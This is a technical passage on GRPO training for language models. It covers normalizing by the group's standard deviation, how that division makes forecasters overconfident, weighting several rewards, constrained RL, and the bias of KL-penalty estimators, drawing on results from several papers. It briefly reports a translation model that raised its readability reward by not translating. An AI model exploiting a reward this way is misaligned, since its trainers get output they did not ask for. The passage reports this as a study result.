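Several groups have run GRPO with and without dividing by the group's spread. Besides those already named, *GDPO* (2026) made this comparison for a model learning to call software tools. The table leaves out Liu and colleagues' comparison because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length, and their runs do not separate the effects of the two changes.

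| Source | Model and task | Runs | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | number not given | ahead by about 3 points on easy and 7 on hard prompts at step 300 | |
| Ge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mostly solved MATH problems | 3 seeds | no distinguishable difference | |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K, 80 steps | 1 seed with, 2 without | 52.6% | 52.9%, 54.4% (length division also dropped) |
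| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 8 benchmarks | number not given | 34.24% | 34.75% (leave-one-out), 34.23% (Dr. GRPO) |
| *GDPO* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, tool use | 5 runs | 30.18% | 29.26% |

Most of these differences are small, and some of the experiments could hardly have found a large one. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GRPO training added only 1.2 points to the untrained model's score of 33.02%. Leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO scored half a point apart, even though they use the same advantage up to a constant factor. In Hou's comparison of four GRPO variants, one of which divides by the mean, the variants' averages span 4.0 points, while two seeds of the same variant differ by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Hou describes the variants as lying within seed noise, which these figures don't clearly support, but two seeds and 80 steps are too few to rank them. In the *GDPO* runs,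 accuracy barely changed, but the model trained without the division never learned the required output format, a problem that comes from combining two rewards.

The 1.5-billion-parameter run by Ge and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that dividing by the spread helps, and the timing of the benefit fits their theory. For the first 100 steps, training with and without the division gave similar results, because the prompts that produced any signal had similar pass rates. The run with the division pulled ahead between steps 100 and 300, as some prompts improved faster than others, and its lead later shrank but didn't disappear. In the 7B run on mostly solved problems, the few prompts that still gave a signal resembled one another, so dividing barely changed their relative weights. When they trained the 7B model on harder problems, the division helped again on AMC, a set of competition questions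 outside the training data, though that result comes from a single seed.

The effect of the division also depends on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards, but improved both the quality and the variety of answers with scores from a reward model. A reward model may give eight similar answers nearly identical scores that differ mostly by noise, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes that noise as large as a real preference. *Part I* (2025), a set of experiments on common RL tricks, took the mean over the whole batch and likewise found training more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy data, with little difference otherwise. Within a single group of eight answers with rewards of 1 or 0, the smallest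 non-zero standard deviation is 0.33, so the division can magnify an advantage by at most a factor of about three.

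## What that division does to confidence and to competing rewards

When every prompt has a fixed right answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation only reweights prompts, and without a KL penalty the best policy is still the one that is always right. But when the reward depends on a chance event, or the trainer adds up several competing rewards, the division can change which policy is best, even with no penalty and unlimited training.

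### Rewarding a stated probability

A model can state a probability that an experiment will work or that a candidate will win an election, and the trainer can score it once the outcome is known. The score has to make honest forecasting the best strategy. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, for an event with probability $q$, the average score is highest only when the forecast $f$ equals $q$. The log score, for example, is $\log f$ if the event happens and $\log(1-f)$ if it doesn't. Its average, $q\log f+(1-q)\log(1-f)$, has slope $q/f-(1-q)/(1-f)$ in $f$, which is zero only at $f=q$.

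In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state probabilities, with the log score as the reward. The training data contain one recorded outcome per question, so the trainer scores every forecast in a group against the same outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 70% and the other half 90%. Their log scores are:

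| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Event does not happen | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 |

The honest forecast scores higher on average, because the 90% forecast loses far more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the 90% forecast has an average advantage of −0.08, and training makes it less likely. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are always +1 and −1, because half the group has one score and half has another. The 90% forecast then gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, so training makes this overconfident forecast more likely.

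For large groups in general, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage of a forecast $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}[A(f)]\approx\frac{q}{\sigma_1}\big(\log f-\mu_1\big)+\frac{1-q}{\sigma_0}\big(\log(1-f)-\mu_0\big)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same quantities when it doesn't. Without the two divisors, the expression is the true advantage. If most forecasts are above 50%, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, because $\log(1-f)$ is steep near $f=1$ while $\log f$ is nearly flat. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident error more than it shrinks the gain from being right.

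The distortion also feeds on itself. Suppose the forecasts cluster tightly around some value $f_0$. Then $\sigma_1$ is proportional to $1/f_0$ and $\sigma_0$ to $1/(1-f_0)$, and the update pushes towards a false target

$$\tilde q=\frac{q f_0}{q f_0+(1-q)(1-f_0)}$$

The odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds that the policy currently states. If the true chance is 70% and the policy states 70%, the target is 84%. Once the policy states 84%, the target is 93%, and this continues until the forecast reaches the end of the permitted range. For events with a true chance below 50%, the forecast moves towards zero. The same formula holds for any smooth strictly proper score, because properness fixes the ratio of the two slopes at $f_0$. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that all such scores would produce overconfidence, and their simulated advantages for the Brier score, which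 is based on the forecast's squared error, follow the same pattern.

### Calibration in two experiments

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, Bereket and Leskovec sort the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

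Their first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly drawn chance of a "yes". The model was a simple table that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to reduce the activity of single genes in human cells. The prompt named the gene and 15 others that characterise a cell trait, and the model stated the probability of a strong effect on that trait. The test used genes absent from the training data.

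| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below, as the formula for $\tilde q$ implies. Chances drawn uniformly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so forecasting 99% for all of them produces an error of about 0.24, close to the measured value.

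Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and moving a forecast from 70% to 99% keeps it on the same side. Ranking did get worse. On the synthetic data, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question was 0.75 with GRPO and 0.82 with the other methods. On the CRISPR data, it was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.72 with the other methods.

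Clipping, which also biases the update, made no difference here. GRPO's error on the synthetic data was 0.239 whether it made one update per batch or ten, even when the clipping limit was as tight as 0.001. All the CRISPR runs used clipping, and three of the four methods were still well calibrated.

The CRISPR comparison may overstate the damage in practice. GRPO's validation score began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the step where the other methods did best, to see what it converged to. Someone monitoring the validation score would have stopped training sooner.

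### More than two outcomes

With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make a forecast less confident, or move probability to the wrong outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent that searches a news archive and then forecasts events. They prove that for a large group, and leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero, the update pushes towards

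$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

where $q_k$ is the chance of outcome $k$ given the evidence the agent has found, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if $k$ happens. The target is honest only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the forecast sharpens. Otherwise it may flatten, as it does in the two-outcome case when the true chance is 70% and the current forecasts cluster around 30%: the target is then 50%.

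The target can even change which outcome looks most likely. Suppose the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the sampled forecasts are right on average. They vary little on the second outcome but differ on how to divide the rest between the first and third. Log-score spreads of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.26 would fit this case and give a target of about 42%, 51% and 7%. The second outcome gains probability only because the forecasts vary so little on it.

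The proof covers one update with the evidence held fixed, but in the real runs the model found different articles on different attempts at the same question. Ye and colleagues therefore trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division, and tested it on 230 later events. They measured forecast error with the multi-outcome Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

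| Training reward | Brier error with division | Without | Unusable forecasts (of 3,188) with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model's error was 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Unusable forecasts are counted as an error of 2, which explains roughly half of the gap in the first row. The second row is better evidence of a distortion, because its two runs had almost the same number of unusable forecasts. Among forecasts usable in both runs, the accuracy of the top choice did not differ significantly. The distortion in these runs was overconfidence, as in the two-outcome experiments.

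A trainer can also ask for caution directly by stating a confidence target in the prompt and changing the reward to match. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the division can cancel this instruction. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a share $\rho$ of the answers has the higher one, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ for those answers and $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$ for the rest, however far apart the rewards are. A ten-point penalty for a wrong answer then has the same effect as a one-point penalty. To fix this, the paper still subtracts the mean but drops the division.

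### Several rewards in one sum

Trainers often want answers that are correct, follow a format and stay within a length limit. They usually give each reward a weight, add the weighted rewards, and apply GRPO to the sum. They can instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation in the group before weighting and adding. Both methods change the weights they set.

In this example, correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, and each reward is either 1 or 0. The table shows the weight each reward ends up with in four groups of eight answers. A dash means all eight answers have the same value of that reward, so that reward contributes nothing.

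| Group | Correctness, sum divided | Format, sum divided | Correctness, each divided | Format, each divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, all in format | 2.31 | – | 2.31 | – |
| None right, 4 in format | – | 2.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 right but out of format, 6 wrong but in format | 4.62 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 4 right, only one answer (a wrong one) out of format | 1.72 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 1.51 |

Dividing the sum keeps the ratio of 2 to 1 within a group but not between groups. In the second group only the format varies, so its weight cancels out, and a weight of 0.05 would give the same advantages as 0.5. In the third group the two rewards compete and partly offset each other, so the sum has little spread, and dividing by that small spread enlarges every difference within the group. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that opposed rewards can bring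 the divisor close to zero, which turns noise into large advantages.

Dividing each reward separately preserves a reward's weight when only that reward varies, but it changes the rewards' relative weights within groups. In the last row, format counts for three quarters as much as correctness because only one answer breaks the format. With 1-or-0 rewards, the designer's weights apply to a curved function of each pass rate, like the arcsine in the previous section, instead of to the pass rate itself.

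This can reverse the choice between two policies. Suppose the model can write a long answer that is right 80% of the time but always exceeds the length limit, or a short one that is right 40% of the time and always within the limit. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.38 for length, the written objective is 0.80 for long answers and 0.78 for short ones, so the best policy always writes long answers. When each reward is divided separately in groups of eight, switching to short answers loses 0.77 on the correctness curve and gains 0.80 on the length curve, so the best policy always writes short answers.

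### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, recommends dividing each reward separately and then rescaling the combined advantages over the whole batch. It argues that dividing the sum loses information. For example, with two answers and two 1-or-0 rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that GRPO on the sum cannot distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, while dividing each reward separately can. But the written objective doesn't distinguish them either. A trainer who wants the objective to distinguish them should change the weights or the rewards, because the distinctions added by dividing separately depend on how much each reward happens to vary in the group.

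Separate normalisation usually did better than normalising the sum in the experiments. Over five runs on tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 32.8% accuracy with separate normalisation and 30.2% with the sum, and it formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. *GDPO* also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, separate normalisation gave 53.1% accuracy with 0.2% of answers over the limit, while the sum gave 50.2% with 2.1% over. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% but exceeded the limit 86% of the time, so both runs shortened answers at some loss of accuracy.

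Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 did little to restore the balance, changing the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The cancellation of weights may contribute to this when GRPO divides the sum, but it can't explain the result for separate normalisation. *GDPO* attributes the small effect to the fact that length is much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change and separate normalisation, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. The change is also easy to inspect because it appears in the written objective.

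Some failures in training with several rewards come from the written objective itself. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, so it dominated the sum. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to raise that score by not translating. After training, 68.7% of its outputs for the Chinese task were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before. Training without the division gave 70.7%, and normalising each reward separately gave 5.6%.

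In that case separate normalisation corrected badly scaled rewards, but a simpler method also worked. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, before training, and used those values throughout. The model again translated properly, with slightly lower scores than under separate normalisation. Using fixed values amounts to choosing new weights for the rewards, so the person training the model still knows what the run is maximising. But the values can go out of date or fit other kinds of text badly.

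*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes separate normalisation as a one-line setting in TRL, a widely used training library. It doesn't help with overconfident forecasts, however. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proves that with a single reward, the method in *GDPO* gives GRPO's advantages multiplied by a constant for the batch, so it still divides by the group's spread.

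### Limits instead of weights

For safety, a designer may find it more natural to set a limit, such as at most 1% of attempts breaking a rule. The usual technique, a Lagrangian method, gives each rule a penalty weight and adjusts it during training, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. This works only if changing the weight affects the policy predictably.

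Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that dividing the weighted sum by its spread changes the weight each component receives. The effective weight on the standardised violations of rule $k$ is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, where $\lambda_k$ is the chosen weight, $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rule's violations and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the weighted sum. Changing any weight changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weight on the task reward and every other rule. To avoid this, they standardise each component before combining them.

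They tested it in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running its battery low in at most 1% of cases. Dividing the sum kept violations near zero even after the learned weights had become small, so the agent was far more cautious than the designer had asked. This fits the second row of the table above, because a small weight has the same effect as a large one when the attempts in a group differ only in whether they touched lava. When each component was standardised instead, the agent used the risk it was allowed.

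Standardising the reward components separately also helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn to drive in simulation. Its overall score rose from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on synthetic ones, though it made less progress along the route. On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of questions correctly, using 257 tokens per answer, when the components were standardised separately, and 73.1%, using 120 tokens, when their sum was divided. Much of the difference may reflect how strongly each run's training favoured short answers.

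Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly follow the original constrained objective either. The error probably matters less than it would with fixed weights, because the training program keeps adjusting each penalty until violations meet the limit.

### What accuracy can hide

Dropping the division fixes overconfident forecasts but can do harm when there are several rewards. In *GDPO*, for example, a tool-use model trained without the division never learned its output format (see the previous section). The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The model probably failed because it lacked the division, which enlarges the format signal in groups where correctness hardly varies. Comparing the runs with and without the division by accuracy alone would have missed this failure, just as accuracy on the CRISPR questions did not reveal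 that GRPO's calibration error was eight times as large. A team making this comparison needs to track each reward separately, and calibration too if the model states probabilities.

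## Why the usual KL penalty has the gradient of a different penalty

Dividing by the group's spread alters the reward term of the written objective. GRPO's update also departs from the gradient of the other term, the KL penalty. GRPO's KL term multiplies each token's score (see the first section) by the factor that a penalty on the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, would produce. The discrepancy arises because GRPO takes a formula that measures the KL well and trains on its derivative.

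### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The KL, like the expected reward, is an average over too many responses to list, so the training program estimates it from those it has already sampled.

Let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, where $y$ is a sampled token or a whole response. Three estimates are in common use:

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w$$

The KL is the average of the log-ratio $k_1$, so $k_1$ is an unbiased estimate. It is also noisy, and it is often negative although the KL never is. John Schulman proposed $k_2$ and $k_3$ in a blog post on measuring the KL more precisely. The estimate $k_2$ uses the square of the log-ratio, so it is never negative, but it is slightly biased when the two policies are close and more so when they are not. The third estimate adds $w-1$ to $k_1$. The average of $w-1$ is zero, because $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,w=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=1$,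 so $k_3$ is unbiased too. It is also never negative, and the fluctuations of $w-1$ partly cancel those of $k_1$. In Schulman's test on two bell curves with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true KL and that of $k_3$ was 1.4 times.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, each a single token. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the current policy has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL is 0.193.

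| Estimate | Value for the 0.8 answer | Value for the 0.2 answer | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

For plotting the KL on a chart during training, $k_3$ is a good choice.

### The two parts of the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, and an unbiased estimate of a quantity need not have an unbiased gradient. As the first section noted, the gradient of an average has two parts when the averaged quantity $f$ depends on the parameters as well as on the sample:

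$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)f(y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(y)\big]}_{\text{direct part}}$$

Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a KL estimate computed from samples gives only the direct part of the gradient, because the software treats the samples as fixed.

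Write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ for the score. The derivatives of the three estimates are

$$\nabla_\theta k_1=s,\qquad \nabla_\theta k_2=k_1\,s,\qquad \nabla_\theta k_3=(1-w)\,s$$

For $k_1$, the direct part is the average score, which is zero. The sampling part, $\mathbb{E}[k_1 s]$, is therefore the whole gradient of the KL.

For $k_3$, the two parts together must give the same total, because $k_3$ averages to the KL whatever the parameters are. But the direct part alone is

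$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-w)\,s\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos use the two names the other way round and write that $k_3$ minimises "reverse" KL.)

The derivative of $k_2$ is $k_1 s$, which averages to the gradient of the KL. This works only because the program leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. Including both parts would give the gradient of the average of $k_2$, and that average is not the KL.

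### In the reward or in the loss

A program can apply the penalty in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a constant, which multiplies the score and supplies the sampling part. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, which supplies the direct part. The table shows five combinations. The last column gives the penalty's expected gradient in the two-answer example, with respect to the log-odds of the answer with probability 0.8. A positive number means training pulls this answer's probability back towards 0.5.

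| Placement | Multiplier on the score | Expected gradient | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $k_1$ | reverse KL | 0.222 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 1 | zero | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $k_1$ | reverse KL | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ in the loss (GRPO) | $1-w$ | forward KL | 0.300 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $k_3$ | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.078 |

**$k_1$ in the reward** was the standard method before GRPO, and it follows the written objective. But if the program subtracts the penalty before computing GRPO's normalised advantages, it also divides the penalty by the group's spread. When all eight answers in a group are right, only the penalty varies between them, so the division cancels $\beta$, as it cancelled the format weight in the previous section. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids this, as does applying the penalty after normalising the rewards.

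**$k_1$ in the loss** has no regularising effect, because its derivative doesn't contain the reference policy. Every sample gets the same push, as if the program had added a constant to all the rewards. The pushes cancel on average, leaving only noise proportional to $\beta$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Dr. GRPO team) use this case in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* to argue that people should choose a KL term by its gradient and not by how well it estimates the KL.

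Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient for a single token, even though $k_2$ is the only one of the three estimates whose value is biased.

**$k_3$ in the loss** agrees with $k_2$ while the policies are close, because $\log w\approx w-1$ near $w=1$. Further away, the multipliers on a token's score differ greatly:

| Token's probability compared with the reference | $k_2$ in the loss | $k_3$ in the loss |
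|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times higher | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times higher | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10 times lower | −2.30 | −9 |
| 100 times lower | −4.61 | −99 |

GRPO's multiplier never exceeds 1 for a token that has become more likely than under the reference, but it can be arbitrarily negative for a token that has become much less likely. Those less likely tokens also add noise, because they rarely appear in the samples but have large multipliers. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the token appears about once in a thousand samples and has a multiplier of −499, compared with −6.2 under $k_2$.

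**$k_3$ in the reward** pushes the example's policy away from the reference. The policy has made one answer too rare, and that answer has a $k_3$ of 0.584, against 0.095 for the other answer. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward penalises the rare answer more and makes it rarer still. With $k_1$, the rare answer's penalty is negative, so subtracting it raises the reward. The push from $k_3$ isn't always in the wrong direction, since that depends on the reference probabilities, but near the reference it is always much weaker than the correct pull. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, on a toy model of binary sequences small enough to calculate the true gradient. Only $k_1$ in the reward was unbiased, and $k_3$ in the reward had the largest bias. The paper also reports that language-model training collapsed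 with $k_3$ in the reward.

### Restoring the missing part

Shah and colleagues note that a program can recover the full gradient by adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss. In the example, the two contributions from $k_3$ are −0.078 and 0.300, which add up to the correct 0.222.

A neater way uses the ratio $r=\pi_\theta/\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta)$, where sg ("stop-gradient") tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The ratio always equals 1, but its derivative is the score. Multiplying $k_3$ by it gives

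$$\nabla_\theta(r\,k_3)=k_3\,s+(1-w)\,s=(w-1-\log w+1-w)\,s=k_1\,s$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) calls this version K3++ and also lists a simpler one, K4, which multiplies the ratio by $k_1$ held constant. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that the "k3+" option in the training library verl reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the derivative of $k_2$. All three give the gradient $k_1 s$ on every sample, so they produce identical training updates. With K3++ and k3+, the monitoring chart also shows the less noisy $k_3$.

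For a single token, a program can sum over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling. This removes the noise from the choice of that token, but the program must keep a probability in memory for every vocabulary entry at every position. Zhang and Ba propose summing exactly over the $k$ most likely tokens, then adding one token sampled from the rest, weighted so that both the value and the gradient stay unbiased. In their synthetic test, this always had a smaller gradient error than sampling alone. With few samples, ignoring the tokens outside the top $k$ did even better, because the bias it introduced was smaller than the noise it removed. They suggest considering this second method when $k$ is large.

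### How the optimum moves

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the reference, so a run that minimised only the penalty would end in the same place with either. Adding a reward separates them. The optimum under reverse KL is $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{R/\beta}/Z$. For forward KL, set the derivative of $\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)+\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$ to a constant $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. This gives $R+\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi=\lambda$, and so

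$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)}$$

Take the two-answer prompt again, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, and give the good answer a reward of 1 and the bad one 0. At $\beta=0.5$, the good answer ends at $e^2/(1+e^2)=0.88$ under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the condition that the probabilities add up to one gives $\lambda=1.309$, and the good answer ends at 0.81. The gap is far larger at small $\beta$:

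| $\beta$ | Bad answer at the reverse-KL optimum | Bad answer at the forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.04 | 0.0000000014% | 2.0% |

Under reverse KL, the penalty for dropping the bad answer completely is only $\beta\log 2$, so when $\beta$ is small the optimal policy almost drops it. Under forward KL, that penalty is infinite, because it contains $-\log\pi$ for every answer that the reference might give. So for small $\beta$, the bad answer keeps roughly $\beta$ times its probability under the reference. The last row uses the value of $\beta$ from *DeepSeekMath*, though GRPO's division by the spread would also change the optimum in a real run.

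With 1-or-0 rewards, choosing a different $\beta$ can compensate for the difference on any one prompt, but no single value reproduces the written objective over a training set of prompts with different pass rates. Both optima multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so forward KL at one $\beta$ matches reverse KL at some other $\beta$. The matching value depends on how often the reference policy passes the prompt. Forward KL with $\beta=0.1$ is equivalent to reverse KL with $\beta=0.19$ when the pass rate is 5%, 0.33 when it is 50%, and 0.41 when it is 95%.

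Tang and Munos tested the prediction on a simulated problem with 100 possible answers and random rewards. They trained a policy with the gradient of $k_3$ in the loss. As they increased the number of samples, the policy kept getting closer to the forward-KL optimum, but its distance from the reverse-KL optimum stopped shrinking.

### Tokens and whole responses

So far each answer has been a single token. For a longer response, the log-ratio of the whole is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and the gradient of the written penalty is

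$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}k_{1,u}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The multiplier on a token's score contains the log-ratios of that token and all later tokens. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the current token cannot change them. Later ones are included because each token affects what the model writes afterwards, and therefore how far the rest of the response departs from the reference.

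A loss that sums a separate $k_2$ for each token leaves this effect out, because the multiplier on token $t$ in its gradient is only $k_{1,t}$. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient.

The omission can change which response is more likely. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the reference policy gives each equal probability. After A, the next token is either right, with reward 1, or wrong, with reward 0, and the reference policy again gives each equal probability. After B, the reward is 0.8 whatever follows. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy after A produces the right token 88% of the time. Its average reward is 0.88 and its drift penalty is 0.16, so A is worth 0.72. B is worth 0.8, because it needs no drift after the first token. The optimum of the written objective therefore gives A a probability of 46%. With a token-level loss, the update at the first token leaves out the 0.16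 penalty, so A is treated as worth 0.88 and training settles at 54%.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss have the same expected gradient, but the proof treats the whole response as a single action, as the paper states in a footnote. In the proof, $k_2$ is therefore half the square of the summed log-ratio, $\frac12(\sum_t k_{1,t})^2$, and its derivative multiplies every token's score by the full sum. GRPO-style code instead squares each token's log-ratio separately, $\frac12\sum_t k_{1,t}^2$. This omits the products of different tokens' log-ratios, which carry the effect of one token on another, so the equivalence doesn't hold for code that computes $k_2$ token by token. The proof is therefore consistent with Tang and Munos, who show that a loss built from token-level terms doesn't have the gradient of the full KL, even when each term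 is correct for its own token.

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the full gradient only if the program adds up the penalties over the rest of the response, as RL programs normally do with rewards that arrive at different times. If it subtracts each token's penalty only from that token's own advantage, the gradient is again the token-level one.

In GRPO, the derivative of the $k_3$ penalty is the gradient of forward KL at each token, given the text so far. But forward KL between whole responses averages over responses sampled from the reference policy, whereas GRPO samples them from the policy being trained. Tang and Munos conclude that the penalty's update isn't even a partial gradient of a known divergence between whole responses.

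Zhang and Ba still recommend the token-level penalty for long reasoning. They accept that the full version matches the written objective, but object that it penalises each token for the divergence of everything after it. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the first token's multiplier is a sum of 10,000 log-ratios, most of which have little to do with that token, so the full gradient is right on average but very noisy. They also argue that the penalty matters less when the reward is reliable, as it is with an automatic checker. Tang and Munos show two ways to reduce the noise without introducing bias. One leaves out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which removes nearly half the terms. The other subtracts the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch as a baseline. In their experiments, the full gradient works better when the policy is far from the reference.

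### Samples from an older policy

When a run takes several gradient steps on each batch, all but the first use samples from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GRPO corrects for this in the reward term with the importance ratio $\rho$, but does not weight the KL term. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify this as an error and multiply $k_3$ by $\rho$. The missing weight affects every KL estimate differentiated in the loss, including $k_2$, whose gradient is correct only when the samples come from the current policy.

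DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, made the same correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model. The new penalty for each token is

$$\rho\,k_3=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

Multiplying by $\rho$ corrects for the age of the samples. It also restores the missing sampling part of the gradient, because the software differentiates $\rho$, whose derivative is $\rho s$. By the same algebra as for K3++, the derivative of the product is $\rho\,k_1 s$, which averages to the gradient of token-level reverse KL. The new formula therefore has a different gradient from GRPO's original one even on the first step after sampling, when $\rho$ equals 1.

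The DeepSeek report describes a problem with tokens that have become much less likely than they are under the reference. The original formula gives these tokens unbounded weights, which make the updates noisy and the training unstable. In an extreme case, a token has a probability of 0.1 under both the old policy and the reference, but only 0.001 under the current policy. GRPO multiplies the token's score by $1-100=-99$, while the corrected formula multiplies it by $0.01\times\log 0.01\approx-0.046$.

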